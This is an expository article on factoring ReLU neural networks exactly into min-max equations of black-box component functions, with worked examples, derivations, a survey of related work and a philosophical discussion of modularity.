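# Factoring a Neural Network into an Equation of Black-Box Functions

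## What does it mean to factor a network into black-box functions?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which are set in training by fitting examples. Anyone who has the constants can compute the output for a given input, but reading them does not show why the network produces that output. Interpretability research looks for descriptions of trained networks that people can follow. In 2020 Christopher Snyder and Sriram Vishwanath, two engineers at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed an unusual description. They rewrote a trained network exactly as an equation in several other functions, and left each of those functions unexplained for the moment. They acknowledged that other equations were possible. It matters how arbitrary the choice is, because people study the parts to learn about the network, not about the person who chose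 the equation.

### ReLU networks and gate patterns

The method applies to ReLU networks. Such a network takes a list of numbers as input (the brightness of each pixel in an image, for example) and passes it through a series of layers, each of which consists of neurons. A neuron computes an affine function of the numbers it receives, that is, a weighted sum plus a constant. It then applies the function R(z) = max(0, z), the "rectified linear unit" or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If h is the list of values in one layer before R acts on them, the list in the next layer is

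A·R(h) + b,

where the table A holds the weights and the list b holds the constants. The last layer gives the output and does not apply R.

A very small network shows everything that matters here. Suppose that a refrigerator is safe between 1 and 5 degrees Celsius. The network has one input, the temperature x, and two neurons, which compute x − 3 and 3 − x. Its output is

N(x) = 2 − R(x − 3) − R(3 − x).

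At 4 degrees the neurons hold 1 and −1, R turns the −1 into 0, and the output is 1. At 8 degrees the output is −3.

A neuron is on when its value before R is positive, and off otherwise. An input's gate pattern lists which neurons are on and which are off (Snyder and Vishwanath call this the "network state"). The refrigerator network has the pattern on–off above 3 degrees and off–on below 3 degrees. At exactly 3 degrees both neurons are off, and no temperature turns both on. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible gate patterns, but often many of them never occur.

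While the gate pattern stays the same, each R either passes its number along or returns zero, so only weighted sums and constants remain and the output is an affine function of the input. In the example, N(x) equals 5 − x above 3 degrees and x − 1 below. The whole network computes a piecewise linear function, a continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that this holds in general, because a single neuron is piecewise linear with two pieces, and weighted sums and compositions of piecewise linear functions are also piecewise linear. Conversely, for every piecewise linear function there is a ReLU network that computes it. The pieces meet at inputs where some neuron switches on or off. *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) uses this fact to recover many networks' weights from their outputs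 alone.

### How minima and maxima become AND and OR

A network that sorts inputs into two classes needs only one output number, N(x). The answer is yes if N(x) ≥ 0 and no if N(x) < 0. The refrigerator network gives yes from 1 to 5 degrees and no elsewhere. The inputs where the sign changes form the decision boundary. The refrigerator network's boundary is two temperatures, while the boundary of a network that classifies images with hundreds of pixels is a bent surface in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

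The same network has a second description, with no neurons in it:

N(x) = min(x − 1, 5 − x).

This gives 1 at 4 degrees and −3 at 8 degrees, as before, but each term now has a plain meaning. Here x − 1 ≥ 0 means "not too cold", and 5 − x ≥ 0 means "not too warm". The smaller of two numbers is at least zero exactly when both are, so min(a, b) ≥ 0 means a ≥ 0 AND b ≥ 0. The refrigerator is therefore safe when it is not too cold AND not too warm.

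A maximum expresses OR. The larger of two numbers is at least zero exactly when at least one of them is, so max(a, b) ≥ 0 means a ≥ 0 OR b ≥ 0. An alarm for the same refrigerator could compute max(1 − x, x − 5) and sound when the result is at least zero. At 8 degrees the two terms are −7 and 3, so the maximum is 3 and the alarm sounds.

Sets give another way to picture this. Each function a has a set of inputs for which a(x) ≥ 0. A minimum corresponds to the intersection of such sets and a maximum to their union:

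{min(a, b) ≥ 0} = {a ≥ 0} ∩ {b ≥ 0}
{max(a, b) ≥ 0} = {a ≥ 0} ∪ {b ≥ 0}

The safe temperatures are the overlap of "1 and above" with "5 and below". The alarm temperatures are "1 and below" together with "5 and above". (At exactly 1 and 5 degrees both rules give yes, because zero counts as yes.)

The translation also works for nested expressions. For example, min(a, max(b, c)) ≥ 0 means a ≥ 0 AND (b ≥ 0 OR c ≥ 0). Snyder and Vishwanath (2019), in *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, state the rule for a maximum of any number of minima and apply it once for each level of nesting. Translating the equation in minima and maxima into a logical formula loses information. Outputs of −3 and −0.1 both become "no", so the equation can't be recovered from the formula.

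### The min-max equation and its components

A black-box function is a function whose outputs people can compute but which nobody has yet described in human terms. A factorization of a network N is an exact rewriting of its output,

N(x) = C(φ₁(x), …, φₖ(x)) for every input x,

in which the φ's are the component functions and C is the combining rule. Despite the name, no multiplication need be involved. "Exact" means equality on all inputs, including ones that look nothing like the training examples and ones that somebody has designed to fool the network. A min-max equation is a factorization whose combining rule uses only nested minima and maxima, such as

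N(x) = min(φ₁(x), max(φ₂(x), φ₃(x))).

Snyder and Vishwanath call this a "MinMax-Representation" and its component functions "Character Functions".

In the refrigerator example, the components are affine and easy to read. Whether this is true in a deep network depends on the cut layer, the layer at which the expansion stops. If the expansion continues down to the input, every component is affine, but there may be an enormous number of them. If it stops a layer or two below the output, there are fewer components, but each is a black box that contains all the lower layers.

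A minimum or maximum of several numbers is always one of those numbers, and nesting does not change that. So for every input at least one component function has the same value as the network. The component region of φᵢ is the set of inputs where this happens:

{x : φᵢ(x) = N(x)}.

The paper uses the term "Attribute Space". Inside its region, a component matches both the network's numerical output and its yes-or-no decision, so anyone who understands the component there also understands the network there. If the other components are held fixed, a small change to one component can alter the network's output only at inputs where that component already equals or nearly equals the output.

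Together the component regions cover the whole input space, but they can overlap. In the refrigerator example, the region for x − 1 is "3 and below" and the region for 5 − x is "3 and above", so both contain the temperature 3. Overlaps can be much larger than a single point. Adding R(5 − x) as a third term inside the minimum leaves the output unchanged at every temperature, but the new term ties with 5 − x from 3 to 5 degrees. The regions therefore don't form a partition, which would put each input in exactly one region, unless one adds a tie-breaking rule, such as assigning ties to the lowest-numbered component.

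Each data sample is assigned to a component by following the equation from the outside in. At the outermost minimum, the sample goes to the smallest term. If that term is itself a maximum, the sample goes on to the largest of its terms, and so on. The samples that end up at a component are called its "model concept". This procedure resolves some ties. Suppose that φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ in the equation above have the values 1, 1 and 5. The output is 1, so the input lies in the component regions of both φ₁ and φ₂. But the inner maximum is 5, so the sample goes to φ₁ at the outer minimum. Ties between terms at the same level still have to be settled by a convention.

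### Why anyone would want more black boxes

Snyder and Vishwanath propose to interpret a network by first factoring it into several black boxes, with an exact and readable equation that links them to the original. This initially increases the number of things nobody understands, which most attempts to interpret a network try to reduce. The analyst then tries to describe each component with the usual informal tools, such as looking at the inputs it accepts and rejects. If a component is still too obscure, the analyst can factor it again.

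The paper compares interpreting a network from end to end to explaining lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells, from DNA without the concept of a cell. Cells are themselves complicated, and biologists have not finished explaining them, but people can follow and improve an account that includes them.

The equation also determines how much a description of one component explains. In a minimum, the network rejects any input that a single component rejects. If a component is found to reject warm refrigerators, that is a complete reason why the network rejects them, whatever the other components do. In a maximum, one component's acceptance is enough for the network to accept. For this reason, *Factoring a Neural Network into an Equation of Black-Box Functions* puts a minimum outermost when it applies the method to electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), with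 the aim of getting readings of the form "normal if it is not this diagnosis AND not that one". Because the equation is exact, any mistake in the final account must come from the description of a component.

The equation cannot make the components simple. A black box that contains most of the original network may be as hard to describe as the original, which leaves the analyst with several hard problems instead of one. Snyder and Vishwanath concede that they place no limit on how complicated the lower layers may be, and that they know of no theory that guarantees interpretable components exist. The case for the method therefore depends on what people find when they try it on trained networks.

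### Where the method came from and who took it up

The work began as an attempt to explain generalization, a network's ability to handle examples outside its training set. In *Sample Compression, Support Vectors, and Generalization in Deep Learning*, Snyder and Vishwanath (2018) rewrote the output of a network without constants as a sum over paths. A path runs from one input number through one neuron in each hidden layer to the output. In a ReLU network, a path contributes its input number times the product of the weights along it if all its neurons are on, and nothing otherwise, so gate patterns were already central to this description.

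In the logical-circuits paper, dated May 2019 on its title page and put online in March 2020, Snyder and Vishwanath turned to minima and maxima. Their main concern was still generalization, but they now had interpretation as a second aim. They carried the expansion down to the input, so the components were linear classifiers, which are yes/no rules that check the sign of one affine function. For one network with several hundred thousand weights, trained on points in a plane, the result was an OR of just six such rules. The ECG study followed later in 2020 and stopped the expansion early, so its components were black boxes. Snyder's project page, *Interpretable Factorization of ECG AI Classifiers*, describes that study as an application of the logical circuits and lists it as a paper for the 2020 Machine Learning for Healthcare conference.

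The 2019 work appears to have had little direct uptake, and its clearest extension is the authors' own ECG study. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has a category called "functional decomposition", but none of its 319 references is to Snyder and Vishwanath. This is weak evidence of low uptake, because the survey covers networks that are interpretable by design, whereas an analyst derives the min-max equation after training. A practical obstacle to using the method is that keeping the equation small requires knowing which gate patterns occur at the decision boundary. Snyder and Vishwanath found these patterns by checking a grid of points, which quickly becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows, and they left an efficient method as an open problem.

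Other researchers have worked on closely related ideas. *Lattice theory and algebraic models for deep convolutional learning* (2026) relies on Ovchinnikov's theorem that a piecewise linear function on a closed convex domain can be written in max-min form using its own affine pieces. Every ReLU network therefore has at least one min-max equation with affine components. Snyder and Vishwanath add a way to build such an equation from the weights, layer by layer, with the option of stopping at a cut layer. *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) presents both max-min forms and explicit lists of affine pieces with their regions as paths to interpretability, but warns that such a list may be exponentially larger than the network. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) gives an algorithm that turns a trained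 ReLU network into formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1.

People still try to replace whole networks with logic. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) converts an attention network, the type behind current language models, into a circuit of yes/no features joined by AND, OR, NOT and implication. Its trade-off is the opposite of the ECG study's. Every unit in the circuit is meant to be readable, but the circuit has to match the network's decisions only well enough to run in its place.

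## How is the equation derived from the network's weights?

The derivation uses the fact that, for any number z, R(z) is the larger of 0·z and 1·z. One can therefore try both factors and keep the larger result instead of checking whether a neuron is on. Snyder and Vishwanath replace every R in the network with such a choice, then move the choices to the front of the formula, where they form the nested maxima and minima.

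### One layer

Let z be the list of values in the last hidden layer before R acts on them. The output of the network is

N(x) = b + A·R(z).

Some weights in A are positive and some are negative. Write A = A₊ − A₋, where A₊ keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and A₋ holds the sizes of the negative weights in the same way. Then

N(x) = b + A₊·R(z) − A₋·R(z).

Now let μ be a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per neuron, and let μ∘z be the product of the two lists, entry by entry. No weight in A₊ is negative, so picking the better factor for each neuron also gives the largest possible sum. The term A₊·R(z) is therefore the maximum of A₊·(μ∘z) over all lists μ. The last term works the same way with a second list, τ, but it has a minus sign in front. Minus a maximum is a minimum of negatives, as in −max(p, q) = min(−p, −q). This gives

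N(x) = max over μ, min over τ of [ b + A₊·(μ∘z) − A₋·(τ∘z) ].

The lists μ and τ affect separate terms, so the minimum could just as well stand outermost, as it does in the ECG study.

A network with one input and two neurons shows the steps:

N(x) = −0.5 + R(x) − 2R(x − 1).

The first neuron has a positive weight, so its gate m belongs to μ. The second has a negative weight, so its gate t belongs to τ. The expression in brackets is −0.5 + m·x − 2t·(x − 1), and the two gates have four possible settings:

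| | second gate off (t = 0) | second gate on (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| first gate off (m = 0) | −0.5 | 1.5 − 2x |
| first gate on (m = 1) | x − 0.5 | 1.5 − x |

The equation takes the minimum of each row and then the maximum of the two results:

N(x) = max( min(−0.5, 1.5 − 2x), min(x − 0.5, 1.5 − x) ).

Three inputs are enough to visit every piece of the function:

| x | first row | second row | maximum | network's own output |
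|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | min(−0.5, 3.5) = −0.5 | min(−1.5, 2.5) = −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 + 0 − 0 = −0.5 |
| 0.5 | min(−0.5, 0.5) = −0.5 | min(0, 1) = 0 | 0 | −0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 0 |
| 2 | min(−0.5, −2.5) = −2.5 | min(1.5, −0.5) = −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 + 2 − 2 = −0.5 |

The first row can never reach zero because it contains the constant −0.5. The classifier therefore outputs yes exactly when x ≥ 0.5 AND x ≤ 1.5.

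The component 1.5 − 2x is necessary, even though no input ends up at it when the equation is followed from the outside in. Without it, the first row would always be −0.5, and at x = 3 the equation would give −0.5 where the network gives −1.5. A component without samples may therefore still be necessary. Snyder and Vishwanath (2020), in *Interpretable Factorization for Neural Network ECG Models*, also obtained components with no samples and left them out of their pictures. They attribute these components partly to how they searched for gate patterns and partly to the method itself, which guarantees a correct equation but not the shortest one.

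### Deeper networks

If there are more hidden layers, the lower ones compute z, and each component is a smaller network with the same lower layers as the original but without the last hidden layer. Its output is a fixed weighted sum of the values that used to enter that layer. Any remaining R is in the lower layers, and repeating the step removes these one layer at a time.

Each minus sign between a gate and the output switches whether that gate goes under a maximum or a minimum. Suppose that the output is 1 − R(h), with h = R(u) − R(v), where u and v are values in the layer below. Increasing R(u) raises h, which can only lower the output, so the gate for u must go under a minimum. R(v) passes through two minus signs, so the gate for v must go under a maximum.

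Snyder and Vishwanath keep track of this with a function P that they call the "net operand". It takes two complete sets of gate settings, μ and τ, each with one list per hidden layer. At the bottom it is just the first affine map, P₀(x) = b₀ + A₀·x. The rule for adding a layer is

Pₖ₊₁(μ, τ, x) = b + A₊·(μₖ₊₁∘Pₖ(μ, τ, x)) − A₋·(τₖ₊₁∘Pₖ(τ, μ, x)),

where b, A₊ and A₋ belong to the new layer. In the last term μ and τ have changed places, which accounts for the minus sign. For fixed gate settings, P is an affine function of x.

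Theorem 1 of the logical-circuits paper states that the network's output is a nested maximum and minimum of this function. For two hidden layers it reads

N(x) = max over μ₂, min over τ₂, max over μ₁, min over τ₁ of P₂(μ, τ, x).

Each additional hidden layer adds another maximum and minimum to the front of the equation. Replacing every maximum with OR and every minimum with AND gives the logical circuit.

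The equation is far too long to use in this form. Each neuron has one gate in μ and one in τ, so n hidden neurons allow 4ⁿ combinations, or about a trillion for 20 neurons.

### Why the actual gate pattern is a saddle point

A neuron in the first layer usually feeds many neurons in the second, and all these uses share one μ gate and one τ gate in the equation. Theorem 1 still holds because the setting the neuron actually has is the best one for every use.

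P is like the score in a game where one player sets the μ gates to maximize it and the other sets the τ gates to minimize it. When P is written out in full, each μ gate in the first layer multiplies its neuron's value by a factor that is never negative, and each τ gate multiplies it by a factor that is never positive. Both players therefore do best to turn on exactly those neurons whose values are positive, whatever the settings in later layers. The second layer then receives its true values, so the same argument applies there and in every later layer.

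Let σ be the actual gate pattern for the input x. For all settings μ and τ,

P(μ, σ, x) ≤ N(x) ≤ P(σ, τ, x),

and P(σ, σ, x) = N(x). This is called a saddle point: starting from σ, the first player can't raise the score alone and the second can't lower it alone. In the example at x = 2, both neurons are on and the matching component, 1.5 − x, has the value −0.5. If the first player turns the first gate off, the score falls to −2.5. If the second player turns the second gate off, it rises to 1.5. So neither has a reason to change anything.

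### Two ways to shorten the equation

The argument works as long as the actual gate pattern is among the options, so Theorem 5 lets both players choose only from gate patterns that occur for some input. The equation still gives the network's exact numerical value. In the nested version, the players choose the gates of the last hidden layer first, then gates of the layer below that occur together with those, and so on down. One can also drop patterns that occur only at isolated points, such as off–off at exactly 3 degrees in the refrigerator network, because both sides of the equation are continuous.

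In the example above, the pattern off–on never occurs, since x cannot be both below 0 and above 1. Dropping it saves nothing here, because the players choose separately. The first can pick off–off and the second on–on, which together again give 1.5 − 2x. Dropping patterns that never occur does save something in larger networks, where they make up most of the 2ⁿ conceivable patterns.

The saddle-point inequalities also imply that the equation is exact at any input whose actual pattern is in the list, even if other patterns are missing. An analyst could therefore collect only the patterns of the training samples. The resulting equation would be exact for those samples and for every other input that shares a pattern with one of them, but it would not be guaranteed to be exact for the remaining inputs.

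The second saving is larger but loses information. Theorem 2 keeps only the gate patterns that occur at the decision boundary, and states that the shortened equation still has the right sign. It need not have the right value, because the actual pattern of an input far from the boundary may no longer be on the list. In the example the output is zero at x = 0.5, where the pattern is on–off, and at x = 1.5, where it is on–on. The first gate is on in both, so the first row of the table disappears and leaves

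min(x − 0.5, 1.5 − x).

The shorter formula is at least zero for x from 0.5 to 1.5 and negative elsewhere, just like the network's output. But at x = −1 it gives −1.5, while the network gives −0.5. The shorter formula is therefore enough to explain the yes-or-no answers, but the longer one is needed to also explain how far an input is from changing the answer.

Theorem 2 can fail if the boundary lies exactly where a neuron switches. For example, the network R(x) − R(−x) computes x, so its answer changes at zero. Both neurons are off there, and this is the only boundary pattern. The formula built from it is zero everywhere, which means yes for every input. Using the patterns on either side of zero fixes this example. This coincidence does not occur for almost all choices of weights.

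Snyder and Vishwanath counted both kinds of patterns in small networks trained on points in a plane. Their largest network had nine hidden layers. After training on the simplest dataset it had 167 gate patterns, of which 2 occurred at the decision boundary. On the second dataset the numbers were 622 and 6, and on the hardest 2,884 and 144. The second of these is the network whose circuit came down to six linear rules. (The appendix lists 1,743 weights and constants for it. The figure of several hundred thousand in the main text matches the appendix's estimate of its capacity, which is a different quantity.)

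The number of terms grows with the square of the number of patterns, because each player picks one pattern. Six boundary patterns allow at most 36 pairs, while 622 patterns allow nearly 390,000. Many pairs give the same component, and the algorithm merges them.

The authors also checked both versions numerically on a network with two inputs. With all occurring patterns, the equation and the network differed only by rounding error. With boundary patterns alone, the values differed, but the signs agreed at every input they tested. These tests cannot establish that the equation and the network agree on all inputs. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether two ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers compute the same function is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a fast method for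 any coNP-complete problem. The claim that the equation is exact therefore has to rest on the derivation.

### Stopping at a cut layer

Snyder and Vishwanath's algorithm builds the equation as a tree, starting from the output:

1. Take the weights that lead from the last hidden layer to the output, and separate the positive ones from the negative ones.
2. Go through the listed gate patterns. Make one branch for each distinct setting of the gates with positive weights, and join these branches with a maximum.
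3. Inside each branch, make a smaller branch for each distinct setting of the gates with negative weights, and join these with a minimum.
4. The gates in each small branch now have fixed settings, so R has disappeared from that layer. Merge the remaining weights with the affine map of the layer below, and start again from step 1 with the merged weights.

The analyst can stop after any round. The leaves of the tree are affine functions if the rounds reach the input, and networks if they stop at a cut layer.

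Expanding the network fully leaves nothing unexplained in the leaves. Liwen Zhang, Gregory Naitzat and Lek-Heng Lim showed in 2018 that any ReLU network is a difference of two maxima of affine functions. The ECG study argues against expanding this far, because so many affine components make the combining rule unreadable.

The number of components grows quickly. In a single round, each gate of the last hidden layer appears once, under either the maximum or the minimum, so a last hidden layer with 5 neurons produces at most 2⁵ = 32 components. The next round can split each of these again. With 50 neurons in that layer, the first round could produce 2⁵⁰ components, about a thousand trillion, unless most of the patterns never occur.

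Stopping early also relaxes the requirements on the network, because the derivation doesn't depend on how the cut layer's values were computed. The ECG network begins with convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of the recording, and max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. Snyder and Vishwanath left all of these inside the black boxes and factored only the ordinary layers at the end, treating the values of the first layer with five neurons as the input. Theorem 2 still applies from there on, because its proof relies on terms that are affine in the input, and above the cut the terms are affine in these five values.

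### Finding the gate patterns

The algorithm needs a list of gate patterns as input. With 100 grid points per dimension, Snyder and Vishwanath's grid search runs the network 10,000 times if it has two inputs and 10 billion times if it has five.

The authors kept the search small in two ways. For handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, they trained networks with an extra linear layer of four to six neurons at the front and searched that layer's values instead of the pixels. For the ECGs, they searched the five values at the cut and made the later layers narrow, which reduced accuracy by no more than 2 to 3 percentage points. This kept the number of linear regions (sets of inputs on which the part above the cut is affine) between about 10 and 100.

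A grid search can miss patterns whose regions are smaller than the grid spacing. In the ECG study, the values at the cut had no natural limits, so the authors used 99th percentiles to bound the grid. By the saddle-point argument, the resulting equation is exact for inputs whose pattern the search found, so it is exact for every input only if the list of patterns is complete.

Complete lists are hard to obtain in general. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting gate patterns is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast method would also solve a large class of counting problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Restricting the search to the decision boundary does not avoid the difficulty. The same paper reports a proof by Vincent Froese and colleagues that deciding whether any input gives a positive output is NP-complete, even for a network with one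 hidden layer and no constants. These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier.

Newer algorithms replace the grid with an exact search. The algorithm in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) starts with the pattern of any one input. The inputs with that pattern form a region with flat sides, described by one linear inequality per neuron. For each neuron, the algorithm solves a small optimization problem to check whether its inequality forms a side of the region. If it does, switching that neuron's gate gives the pattern of the region across that side. The search repeats these steps in each neighbouring region until it finds no new ones.

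With this method they listed every region of networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, which had about 5 million regions on average. They also completed the search for the last three layers of a digit classifier, each with eight neurons, above a five-dimensional hidden layer. The factored part of the ECG network has a similar shape, so an exact list of its regions could probably have replaced the grid. They stopped after 8 million regions, without finishing, in two larger cases, an image classifier with two layers of 64 neurons above a 10-dimensional layer and a house-price model with eight inputs and 128 neurons.

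Other exact methods restrict the search to a bounded set of inputs. In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) listed the regions inside a box, layer by layer, and found about 2.3 million for a network with four inputs and four layers of 32 neurons. The method also handles convolutions, pooling and connections that skip layers, although for convolutional image classifiers they examined only two-dimensional projections. In the worst case, the running time grows roughly like the layer width raised to a power equal to the number of inputs times the number of layers. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) searches a bounded domain because exact counting over the whole input space takes too much computation as networks grow. An equation built from such a list would be exact inside the box, which may be enough when the inputs have known limits, as pixel values do.

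For Theorem 2, searching only along the decision boundary would take less computation. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) comes close to doing this. It writes the network as a difference of two maxima of affine functions and computes where they are equal. For networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons, trained to separate two spirals in a plane, the boundary had 377 flat pieces on average, while the whole function had 1,915. Training on deliberately perturbed examples reduced the boundary to 259 pieces. But the method first computes many combinations unrelated to the boundary, and the paper describes it as impractical for large models, especially those with many inputs or layers.

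None of these papers builds a min-max equation from its list. Their methods make a complete list feasible, without a grid, for the upper part of a network with about five dimensions at the cut and a few dozen neurons above it. An equation based on millions of patterns would still be useless to a human reader. The narrow late layers in the ECG study also kept the equation short enough to read, which faster search alone would not do.

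The number of gate patterns depends on the weights as well as the function the network computes. Stargalla and colleagues give a two-input network that has seven gate patterns, although its function has only three affine pieces. An equation built from the patterns can therefore be longer than the function requires.

### Activations other than ReLU

The derivation extends to other piecewise linear operations. "Leaky" ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. Its output is still the larger of two multiples of z, so a gate selects between two slopes. Max pooling already takes a maximum. Snyder and Vishwanath expected the theory to cover such operations directly but did not work this out.

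No finite set of gate settings can reproduce a smooth activation function, because its slope changes continuously. A nested minimum and maximum of finitely many affine functions is made of flat pieces, so it can approximate a curve but never equal it. The same holds for softmax attention, the part of a language model that computes from the input how much weight each word gets. It uses exponentials and multiplies the weights by other quantities that depend on the input. Gaines and Bi say that their results have no immediate implications for activations that are not piecewise linear, and AffineLens has the same restriction.

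An exact equation is still possible if any attention or smooth activations lie below the cut, inside the black boxes, so that all the layers above the cut are piecewise linear.

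## Why are the components not physical parts of the network?

In the ECG study, Snyder and Vishwanath warn that their factorization does not divide a network as one might divide "an organism into its cells". Yet their lymphoma comparison relies on cells. The concept of a cell helps explain the disease, but a cell is also a separate object that a biologist can remove from the body and observe alone. Nobody can do this with a component function.

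### Components overlap almost completely

After one round of expansion, all the components contain the same lower layers and share the neurons of the last hidden layer. If that layer has five neurons, each neuron is on in 16 of the 32 possible components.

The components also depend on one another. Each one is the output constant plus the contributions of whichever last-layer neurons are on, so six functions determine all 32: the component with every gate off, and the five with a single gate on. The two-neuron example in the previous section has four components, and they satisfy

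(−0.5) + (1.5 − x) = (1.5 − 2x) + (x − 0.5).

An equality of this kind holds whatever the weights are, so nobody can change exactly one of the four components by adjusting the network. But it is possible to change one in the equation, as Snyder and Vishwanath did when they replaced a faulty component of a digit classifier. This gave them a new combination of classifiers joined by AND and OR, not a repaired copy of the old network.

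Nor does the number of components follow the number of neurons. Snyder and Vishwanath trained three networks of different sizes on the second of their datasets of points in a plane:

| Hidden layers | Weights and constants | Gate patterns | Patterns at the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 107 | 121 | 10 |
| 6 | 517 | 166 | 8 |
| 9 | 1,743 | 622 | 6 |

The largest network has 16 times as many weights and constants as the smallest but fewer gate patterns at the decision boundary, and only these patterns enter the shorter, yes-or-no version of the equation. On the hardest dataset, however, the boundary patterns numbered 38, 19 and 144, so a larger network does not always have fewer. In plots of the trained networks, many neurons in the additional layers switch on or off along lines parallel to the boundary. These neurons add gate patterns elsewhere but do not bend the boundary, which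 may explain why a larger network can have fewer patterns there.

### A component is the network with some gates frozen

Although a component is not a piece of the network, it can still correspond to something one could do to the network. Take a network with one input x and two hidden layers. The first hidden layer has a single neuron, which holds x. The second has two neurons, p and q:

p = 2R(x) + 1
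q = R(x) − 1
N(x) = R(p) − R(q)

The neuron p is always on, so only the gate of q varies. One round of expansion gives

N(x) = min(2R(x) + 1, R(x) + 2).

The first term is the original network's output with q frozen off, and the second is its output with q frozen on. In general, every first-round component is the original network with each gate in its last hidden layer frozen on or off, while the lower layers run as usual.

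In the example, q turns on when x exceeds 1. At x = 3, the network outputs 5, which is also the value of the second component. The first component has the value 7, which the network would output at x = 3 if q were held off. The running network never produces 7 for that input, but a programmer can obtain it by setting one number to zero.

Holding a neuron on is a more unusual intervention because it can let through a negative value, which R would normally replace with zero. At x = 0.5, the neuron q has the value −0.5. If its gate is frozen on, this value passes through and the output becomes 2.5 instead of 2. Outside its region, a component may therefore correspond to a state that the network never enters. The component 1.5 − 2x from the earlier example has its gates frozen at off–on, a pattern that no input produces. It equals the network's output only at x = 2/3, where the two lines cross.

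Snyder and Vishwanath say that their method can give a causal understanding of a network's predictions. The frozen-gate reading partly supports this, because each first-round component then predicts the result of a specific experiment, although that experiment is on the whole network.

The minima and maxima have no physical counterpart either. For each input, the running network uses a single gate pattern and never computes the outputs that other patterns would give, or compares them. Since min(a, b) = a − R(a − b), a larger ReLU network could compute the same function using a separate block for each component and further neurons to compare the blocks' outputs. The components would be physical parts of that network.

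### When no frozen copy of the network matches

If the expansion continues for a second round, the frozen-gate reading may fail. It depends on which form of the equation one uses.

The net operand of Theorem 1 gives each neuron two gates, one in μ and one in τ, which change places after a minus sign. In the example, p enters the output with a plus sign and q with a minus sign. The lower neuron feeds both through positive weights. Its μ gate, m, therefore applies on the way to p, and its τ gate, t, on the way to q. With p and q on, the net operand is

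(2m·x + 1) − (t·x − 1) = 2 + 2m·x − t·x.

The choice m = 0 and t = 1 gives the leaf 2 − x, in which the lower neuron is off for p but on for q. In a frozen copy of the network, each neuron has only one gate, which is either on or off. Freezing the gates in every possible way gives 2x + 1, x + 2, 1 − x and the constants 0, 1 and 2, but never 2 − x.

Using only gate patterns that occur does not remove this leaf. The lower neuron is off for negative inputs and on for positive ones, and the two sets of gates can come from different inputs. Theorem 5 then gives

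N(x) = max( min(1, 2 − x), min(2x + 1, x + 2) ).

One could still produce 2 − x with a finer intervention, by cutting the connection from the lower neuron to p while holding both the lower neuron and q on. With three or more hidden layers, even this may not be enough, because a neuron in a middle layer may have to take two different values at once, one for each sign. One would then have to duplicate the neuron.

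The tree algorithm avoids the problem, because it merges the weights of the frozen layer with those of the layer below before it separates positive from negative. With p and q on, the lower neuron has a single merged weight, 2 − 1 = 1, and needs only one gate. The algorithm gives

N(x) = min( max(1, 2x + 1), max(2, x + 2) ).

All four leaves are now frozen copies of the network. The same is true at any depth, since merging always leaves each neuron with one weight to the output. Snyder and Vishwanath used this algorithm for the ECGs, so their second-round components are the ECG network with the gates of two layers frozen. Both equations for the small network are exact and follow from the 2019 paper, but only in the second could freezing neurons produce every component.

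### Dividing the network itself into modules

A physical division would sort the neurons or the weights into groups. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) proposed identifying the parts of a system by how strongly things interact. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Inside, walls that insulate well separate the rooms, and partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, after several hours those in the same room have nearly the same temperature, although the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature.

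Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others over short periods. Over long periods, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. In a table of the rates at which heat flows between cubicles, the entries are large for cubicles in the same room and small or zero for cubicles in different rooms.

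One could make a similar table for a neural network from the sizes of its weights, and look for groups of neurons that are strongly connected internally and weakly connected to each other. The comparison is imperfect because a ReLU network processes each input in a single pass, so it has no short-run or long-run behavior. But the groups would be physical parts in the ordinary sense, because each neuron would belong to one group, and an engineer could damage one group and see how well the others still worked.

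Simon points out that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature but very rare among all conceivable systems. We therefore have to examine a trained network's weights to find out whether it has such groups. A min-max equation, by contrast, exists for every ReLU network, even one in which every neuron interacts strongly with every neuron in the next layer, so the equation's existence is not evidence that the network has modules.

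The components all use the same lower neurons, so changing one weight there can alter every component at once. They can look fully separate at first by Simon's criterion, because no component sends anything to another and they meet only in the combining rule. But they are more like several temperature forecasts for the whole building, each made for a different set of open doors, than like the building's rooms.

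Physical modules may not be cleanly separated either. Paul Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, finds near-decomposability "a little optimistic". He argues that the connections between groups are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict. In a ReLU network, a weak connection between two groups can switch a neuron on or off. This cannot make the output jump, because the function is continuous, but large weights in later layers can amplify a small difference.

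### Analysing what a system can do

An explanation can break something down without dividing it physically. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) describes a strategy that explains a system's capacity through simpler capacities, organized in a way that a program or flow chart could express. For example, an assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order. The simpler capacities in this example belong to separate parts, but Cummins does not require this. Somebody who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, and the simpler capacities involved, such as stirring, belong to the whole person.

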